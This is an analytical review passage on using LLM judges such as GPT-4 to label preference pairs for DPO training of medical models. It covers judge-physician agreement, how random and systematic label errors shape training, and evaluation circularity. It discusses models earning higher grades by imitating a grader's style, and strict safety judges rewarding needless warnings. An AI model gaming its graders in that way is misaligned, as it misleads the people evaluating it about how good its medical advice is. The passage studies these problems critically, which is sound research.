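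Three graduate students in medicine judged the same match-ups between models by the same criteria as GPT-4. They agreed with GPT-4 on the better model in every match-up, but the win rates differed. In conversations with several turns, GPT-4 preferred the new model to ChiMed-GPT, an older medical model, 98.8% of the time and preferred ChiMed-GPT 0.2% of the time. The students preferred ChiMed-GPT in 12.3% of cases. If both judged the same conversations, GPT-4 missed nearly every case in which the students thought the weaker model had done better. A model trained on the students' labels for those cases would learn something beyond which system wrote the answer.

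The students' figures need some caution. In one comparison, the paper reports that the new model won 78% on one dataset and 69% on the other, but it gives a combined win rate of 86%, which is impossible because the combined rate must lie between the two. Huang and colleagues also didn't run GPT-4 with an unranked prompt, so their results can't show whether the ranking helped.

In *LLM-AutoDP*, the same group (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same prompt with two judges, GPT-4 and the medical model Baichuan-M1, to compare versions of a model trained on differently processed data. In one comparison between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4 preferred the team's version by 47% to 43%, while Baichuan-M1 preferred the other by 56% to 43%. Two judges can therefore reach different verdicts even when the criteria have a clear order of priority, because they can still disagree about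 which answer is more accurate.

HealMed goes further towards defining quality by clinical need. Its highest level for completeness requires all the essential information for a clinically appropriate response, and the instructions allow a short answer to earn full marks. The judge should deduct points for a missing contraindication or warning sign, but not for a detail from the reference answer that the patient doesn't need. A separate five-point scale covers potential harm, and its lowest level includes possible death or severe harm. The other three scales cover inappropriate content, agreement with clinical consensus, and agreement with the reference answer. HealMed records language problems separately, and they don't affect the overall score.

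On these scales, the honey answer would lose points for harm, consensus and inappropriate content, and probably for completeness. The overall score is still a plain average of the five scales, but a dangerous error now lowers the score on several of them.

*HealMed* compared GPT-5.5's scores with medical experts' on 45 answers in each of three languages:

| Language | Completeness, experts | Completeness, GPT-5.5 | Safety, experts | Safety, GPT-5.5 | Overall scores within one point |
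|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.28 | 3.38 | 4.36 | 4.22 | 96% |
| Chinese | 4.22 | 3.80 | 4.69 | 4.20 | 89% |
| Japanese | 4.20 | 3.44 | 4.87 | 4.27 | 64% |

GPT-5.5 was stricter than the experts in Chinese and Japanese but not in Thai. Different experts scored each language, so the Japanese experts may have been more generous. HealMed doesn't report how often GPT-5.5 ranked two answers to the same question in the same order as the experts, which is what matters for preference pairs.

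### What rewriting the criteria achieves

Defenders of GPT-4's verdicts can reply that none of this counts against judge models in general. A developer can add a safety criterion, remove the preference for medical vocabulary and relabel Aquila-Med's 9,019 free-text pairs for less than $100. Changing the criteria is much harder when physicians supply the labels, because they would have to reread every pair.

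This is a good reply, but the evidence that new wording makes a judge more accurate is mixed. In the test by DeLucia and colleagues, replacing the three-point scale with the five-point one raised Llama's AUC on HealthBench from 0.53 to 0.65. GPT-5 Mini's rose only from 0.64 to 0.66, and on MedExpert no judge gained more than 0.01. Adding scored examples to the three-point scale raised Llama's AUC on HealthBench to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's to 0.58. A more detailed prompt also made little difference in the earlier study of medical summaries.

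Criteria written for a particular question seem to help more, if their content is right. When physicians wrote the checklist, the three judges' scores for the same answers correlated at 0.68 to 0.77, much higher than with the other rubrics. When the judges wrote their own checklists for MedExpert, they did no better than chance. GPT-5.1's draft rubrics worked well in ClinAlign, but GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferences between the answers. A model can apparently write much of a rubric if clinicians supply the judgement behind it.

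Wang and colleagues recommend separate criteria for different diseases, which would take much less work than writing a rubric for every question. A physician could write one rule that advice about a blood thinner must cover bleeding, and a judge could apply it to every pair of answers about blood thinners, including the warfarin example. ClinAlign partly does this with its 119 general principles.

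A safety criterion also needs testing. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) had a panel of models score health assistants on six criteria and compared the scores with those of licensed clinicians. The models' scores were within one point of the clinicians' 93% of the time on conversational quality but 79% of the time on clinical safety, the lowest figure of the six. The models' safety scores were 0.95 points lower on average. The benchmark's developers consider strictness desirable in an evaluation, but in preference data it could favour answers full of unnecessary warnings if the models penalise answers without them.

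Two judges can also apply the same safety rubric differently. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5 score the same answers, and the measured safety gain from a cautious prompt depended on the judge. The researchers prepared 90 answers for clinicians to review, including extra cases that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Claude Sonnet 5 had called safe, because only clinicians could determine which threshold was right. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes pass marks for medical judges, but only as starting points, since no data exist for calibrating them to particular clinical tasks.

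New criteria are therefore easy to write, but finding out whether they are better still takes clinicians' time. It can take fairly little, because physicians only need to judge the pairs whose label changes. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 pairs with both the old and the new prompt, and 150 labels change. At ten minutes a pair, one physician could judge those 150 in 25 hours, without knowing which prompt produced which label. If the physician agreed with the new label in 90 cases and the old one in 60, the new criteria would have corrected a net 30 labels, or 3% of the sample. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

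## What label errors do to the trained model

Whatever their cause, a judge's wrong labels weaken what the model learns when they are scattered at random. When they are concentrated on one type of question, they can train the model to do the opposite of what it should on those questions.

### How errors change the training target

DPO works on the gains of two answers, which measure how much more likely each has become since this stage of training began. Suppose that the labels for some type of pair favour answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$ with probability $p$, and let $z$ be beta times the difference between the two gains. The average loss on these pairs is then:

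$$-p\log\sigma(z)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(z)=p$, so $z$ equals the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Full training would bring $z$ to this value, making $y_1$ more likely relative to $y_2$ if the value is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the better answer should win 95% of the time, since competent judges sometimes differ. The target is then 2.94. Now let a careless judge reverse 20% of the labels at random. The better answer keeps 80% of its wins and picks up 20% of the other answer's, so it wins 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77% of the time. The target falls to 1.21 but stays positive. For any rate of random reversals $\varepsilon$, the new win rate $p'$ follows:

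$$p'-\tfrac{1}{2}=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

| Labels reversed at random | Better answer wins | Target log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 77% | 1.21 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Random errors weaken the model's preference for the better answer, but don't reverse it unless more than half the labels are wrong. At the start of training, the average push towards the better answer is proportional to $p-\frac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the share of labels that are correct, so reversing 20% of them reduces the push to 60% of its error-free size. Aquila-Med's 400 or so small updates probably ended far from any of these targets, so random errors would mostly have slowed its training. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for a known rate ε of random reversals. It proves a bound on how far the trained model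 falls short of the optimal one, and the reversals raise that bound by a factor of order 1/(1−2ε), which is about 1.7 at 20% and 5 at 40%.

Errors concentrated on one topic have a different effect. Suppose a tenth of the questions concern drug interactions, and the judge reverses every label on those questions but makes no other mistakes. The better answer to a drug-interaction question now wins 5% of the time, and the target is −2.94.

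| | Judge with random errors | Judge with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reversed overall | 20% | 10% |
| Target on drug interactions | 1.21 | −2.94 |
| Target on all other questions | 1.21 | 2.94 |

The judge with the blind spot would agree with physicians more often, but it would train the model to give dangerous advice about drug interactions. Once more than half of the labels for a type of question are wrong, training favors the worse answers to those questions, even if the labels for other types are accurate. In practice, one model learns from all the questions, so correct labels on related questions might partly repair the damage, or a habit of leaving out warnings might spread.

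More data helps only against random errors. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the expected squared error of a training update. If all the labels come from an AI, it is:

$$B^2+\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of AI labels used to compute the update, $\sigma_f^2$ is the random variation from one pair to the next, and $B$ is how far the AI's consistent errors shift the average update away from the correct one. If $B^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_f^2$ is 1,000, the error is 2 with 1,000 labels and 1.01 with 100,000, and it never falls below 1 however many labels are added.

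Even a slight consistent bias can matter when beta is low. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the example of a shift in preference probability from 50% to 53%, which is a log-odds of 0.12. With Aquila-Med's beta of 0.03, full training would multiply the favoured answer's probability relative to the other's by about 55. With a beta of 0.3, the factor would be about 1.5.

A developer can look for blind spots by having a physician check 30 pairs from each type of question, which takes five hours per type at ten minutes a pair. If the judge is right on 80% of a type, it will get half or fewer of the 30 pairs right less than once in 4,000 such checks. Choosing the types is difficult, since a blind spot on blood thinners could go unnoticed in a sample of all questions about medicines.

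### Experiments with random errors

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small model with DPO to write summaries and chat replies. They treated a larger reward model's preferences as correct, so they could control how many labels were wrong. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half of the comparisons with 45% wrong labels, and fewer than half with 50%.

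Gao and colleagues also tried errors that were more common in close pairs, and these did about as much harm as purely random errors at the same rate. They conclude that the rate of errors matters rather than the type. But all three of their error types were unrelated to the subject of the question, so the conclusion doesn't extend to a judge that makes more errors on some subjects than on others.

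Label errors did even less damage in another early experiment. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of reversed labels from 10% to 30% lowered a DPO model's win rate from 83.0% to 79.6%. Before DPO, the same model's win rate was 47.7%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar results for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained with some or all of its labels replaced by random ones. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, it scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half replaced and 53.2% with all replaced. A random label is still right about half the time, so replacing half of the labels is roughly like reversing a quarter. Scores fell most on difficult chat questions and reasoning, which is a poor sign for medicine.

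Several methods try to repair wrong labels during training. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the preferences of the model being trained to estimate whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, and then follows, reverses or mostly ignores the label. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, this method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5%. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), the robust variants beat plain DPO when label noise was high but did slightly worse when it was low.

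*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example of the kind of error such a method can catch. The task was to answer with a single number from 1 to 14. The answer labelled as chosen gave the correct number, then continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The method estimated about a 4% chance that this label was right.

These repairs work only if the model learns enough from the correct labels to recognise a wrong one as an exception. If every label about blood thinners contains the same mistake, none of them stands out, and the method will probably not correct the mistake.

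### Experiments with systematic errors

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, deliberately introduced a bias to see how much of it DPO would pick up. They added a signature to every answer and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured women's names strongly enough to choose them in about 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The starting model signed with a woman's name half the time. After DPO it did so 96% of the time, which made it far more one-sided than the annotators.

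The researchers then used real preferences from 227 annotators on 10,461 pairs of answers. DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or parts of words) and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 310 to 378. Some of the extra length may have been justified. The annotators favoured formatted text about as strongly as long text, but DPO hardly increased formatting. A developer therefore can't predict the effect of a bias from the labels alone and has to measure it in the trained model.

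Their remedy adds a number to the DPO loss for each suspected bias, such as a preference for length. This number can absorb some of the bias, so the model learns less of it. The remedy removed 81% to 95% of the planted biases and about half of the added length. But the developer has to name the suspected feature in advance, and a program has to be able to detect it. For Aquila-Med's pairs, length and GPT-4's authorship would be easy to include, but a missing contraindication would not.

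Ferrara and colleagues also prove that one can't distinguish a bias shared by all annotators from a real difference in quality using the labels alone. They suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. Physicians could provide these judgements for Aquila-Med's pairs.

Adding biased AI labels to a few human ones can make a model worse. Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on a general dataset in which people labelled 5% of the pairs and other models labelled the rest. The AI labellers' mistakes clustered on features such as wordiness and formatting. The table shows how often the resulting reward model chose the answer that people preferred.

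| AI labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and AI labels pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% |
| 50% (an untrained model) | 66% | 55% |

Pooling AI and human labels helped when the AI labeller agreed with people at least 74% of the time and hurt at 66%. The break-even point would change with the share of human labels or the kind of error. Pooling would help at the 79% agreement in UltraMedical, though that figure is probably an overestimate.

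Frankel and colleagues' method adjusts the weight of the AI labels during training, and it beat pooling in every row of the results table. It also beat training on human labels alone by five points when the AI labeller was an untrained model, whose labels contain no information. That gain is hard to explain, so the exact size of the method's advantage is doubtful.

### Findings missing from X-ray reports

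The best medical experiment on systematic errors concerns omissions, which judge models often miss in medical advice. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from radiologists' old reports. These reports often leave out a minor finding when the doctor who ordered the X-ray asked about something else.

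Two radiologists reviewed a sample of chest X-rays for the study. The original reports had left out an enlarged heart in 14 of 32 cases, partial lung collapse in 21 of 55 and fluid around the lung in 16 of 142. The researchers counted a finding as present if either radiologist considered it at least probable, so some of these omissions may be differences of opinion.

To build preference pairs, a language model edited a draft report into two versions, one that mentioned a finding and one that did not. The original report determined which version was labeled as the chosen answer. If the original had left out a real finding, the version without it was chosen, so these errors always favor leaving findings out.

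If a set of X-rays looks 60% likely to show an enlarged heart, but reports leave out 30% of the real cases, the version that mentions the finding wins only 42% of the time. The training target, in log-odds, falls from 0.41 to −0.32, so the model learns to leave out a finding that is probably there. The target keeps the right sign in clear cases, so the harm is greatest in subtle ones.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by deleting the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the reports that mentioned it. The model trained with plain DPO missed more real findings with each increase. A DPO variant designed for general label noise also missed many at the higher rates. This variant gives less weight to labels that fit the model badly, which fails if the model hasn't learned to tell wrong labels from right ones.

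The team's corrected loss uses an estimate of how common each finding actually is. Models trained with it still detected 76% to 77% of real findings when 30% of the mentions were missing, without more false alarms. On real reports, the corrected loss recovered more omitted findings overall than plain DPO, though the test set of 500 X-rays was too small for firm conclusions. It didn't help with enlarged hearts. The method assumes that omissions are random among the cases that have the finding, and for enlarged hearts they were not.

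GPT-4's labels have worked well on a narrower problem in the same field. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a model by Banerjee and colleagues whose reports included invented comparisons with earlier scans. DPO on pairs curated by GPT-4 stopped this without making the reports less accurate. GPT-4 can recognise a mention of an earlier scan from the text alone, which is easier than noticing an omission.

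### Aquila-Med and UltraMedical after training

Zhao and colleagues tested Aquila-Med on three sets of medical exam questions before and after DPO:

| Exam questions | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, medical subjects (English) | 56.2% | 56.4% |
| C-Eval, medical subjects (Chinese) | 50.44% | 53.10% |
| CMB-Exam (Chinese) | 47.63% | 47.12% |

The only sizeable change is the gain on C-Eval, and a handful of questions could account for it because the validation set is small. On CMB-Exam, a much larger test with 11,200 questions, the score fell by half a point, which is about the size of its random error. DPO therefore had little effect on the model's exam knowledge, which was the purpose of the 3,708 pairs built from answer keys.

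Because of those pairs, the exam results also can't be used to judge GPT-4's labels. The pairs reward choosing the correct option, which is what the exams measure, and Zhao and colleagues did not train a model without them. GPT-4's labels could have lowered the exam scores while the answer keys raised them, or had no effect.

GPT-4 graded the model's dialogues as more relevant, complete and proficient after DPO than before, and about equally fluent. GPT-4 had used the same four criteria to choose the winning answers. The model clearly learned something from the labels, but the grades can't show whether a physician would consider its answers medically better.

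UltraMedical's gains were also small. Zhang and colleagues report that DPO raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average over nine medical benchmarks from 75.20 to 76.61, and their 70-billion-parameter model's from 84.62 to 85.57. The smaller model's score on the 100-question medical genetics benchmark rose from 78 to 88, which accounts for 1.11 of its 1.41-point gain. Its average over the other eight benchmarks rose by only 0.34, and two of those scores fell. A second training method raised the genetics score to 87 with the same preference pairs, so the jump may be real, but a gain mostly in genetics is weak evidence of improvement across medicine.

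The gain from DPO also disappeared when each model answered a question several times and only its most common answer counted. The smaller model scored 78.33 before DPO and 78.28 after, and the larger one scored 86.48 before and 86.41 after. DPO apparently made the models give their usual answer more consistently and added little knowledge.

Wrong labels are only one possible reason for these modest results. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the answers in the pairs, most of which came from other models and differed from what their own models would write. They also had a reward model label their own model's answers for another round of training. This raised the average score of a version trained on mixed medical and general data only slightly, from 77.29 to 77.51.

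Free-text results are harder to interpret. On K-QA, a set of real clinical questions, the smaller UltraMedical model scored 0.72 for completeness and 0.09 for false statements, compared with 0.60 and 0.19 for the general Llama 3 model of the same size. But the comparison doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The larger UltraMedical model also made fewer false statements than its general counterpart but was less complete.

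### DPO with more reliable labels

*Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows what DPO can do on clinical tasks when the labels don't depend on a judge. The researchers trained two small open models with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using fewer than 5,000 training examples per task. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B and how the researchers made the pairs. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower it.

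| Task | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection | A physician's diagnosis | The other diagnosis | F1 0.98 | F1 0.95 |
| Answer exam questions without options | The official answer | A random wrong option | 28% | 36% |
| Decide who should reply to a patient | A physician's choice | The other choice | F1 0.58 | F1 0.74 |
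| Decide if a message is urgent | A physician's choice | The other choice | F1 0.79 | F1 0.91 |
| Summarise a discharge note | GPT-4's summary | Llama 2's summary | 4.21 of 5 | 4.34 of 5 |

DPO improved performance on four of the five tasks but made no significant difference on the simplest, recognising an infection. The second model, Mistral 7B, also improved on exam questions, summaries and deciding who should reply, but not on urgency. In the 2024 version, neither method helped significantly on a further task, interpreting laboratory values. Savage and colleagues suggest that rejected answers help a model recognise more complex patterns, but they didn't test this.

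These gains are much larger than Aquila-Med's or UltraMedical's, and physicians graded the exam answers. The published version, *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2025), reports that the two graders agreed on 97.2% of them. But most of these tasks have a single short answer, and no judge model compared two answers to create a pair. The study is therefore good evidence for DPO with reliable labels, but it provides little evidence about GPT-4's verdicts on long medical advice.

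### When one model writes, labels and grades

The summaries in that study are the exception. GPT-4's summary was always the chosen one and Llama 2's always the rejected one, so nobody compared the two before training. GPT-4 then graded the trained models and gave them higher grades than before. A model can therefore earn better grades from GPT-4 by learning to write more like GPT-4, even if the labels aren't based on judgements of individual answers.

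Aquila-Med's dialogue results have the same weakness. GPT-4 wrote one answer in every free-text pair, chose the better answer and graded the trained model. If GPT-4 missed the bleeding risk in the warfarin example at all three steps, the trained model could learn to omit the warning and still score higher because its answers had become longer and more polished.

Two features of the evaluation limit the problem. GPT-4 compared single-turn answers in both orders, and it had a reference solution when it graded multi-turn consultations. Gains in completeness and proficiency on those consultations are therefore stronger evidence than wins in a direct comparison without a reference. Even with both features, GPT-4 could still favour its own style when two answers have the same medical content.

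Exam scores are independent of GPT-4's judgments, but they don't measure how well a model answers patients. A model may correctly choose "increased risk of bleeding" from four options and still fail to mention it to a patient who asks about ibuprofen for back pain. Exams with fixed options also can't show whether a model asks for missing information or sends someone to hospital in time. ClinAlign at least tested its models on HealthBench's free-text conversations.

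A direct test of GPT-4's labels would be to train three models on the same 9,019 pairs of answers and change only the labels. The first model would get GPT-4's verdicts, the second would always get GPT-4's answer as the chosen one, and the third would get random labels. Physicians would then compare the models' answers to new questions without knowing which model wrote them. If they preferred the first model to the second, GPT-4's verdicts would have added something beyond its writing style. With 200 questions and no ties, the first model would have to win about 57% of the comparisons for the difference to be statistically significant.
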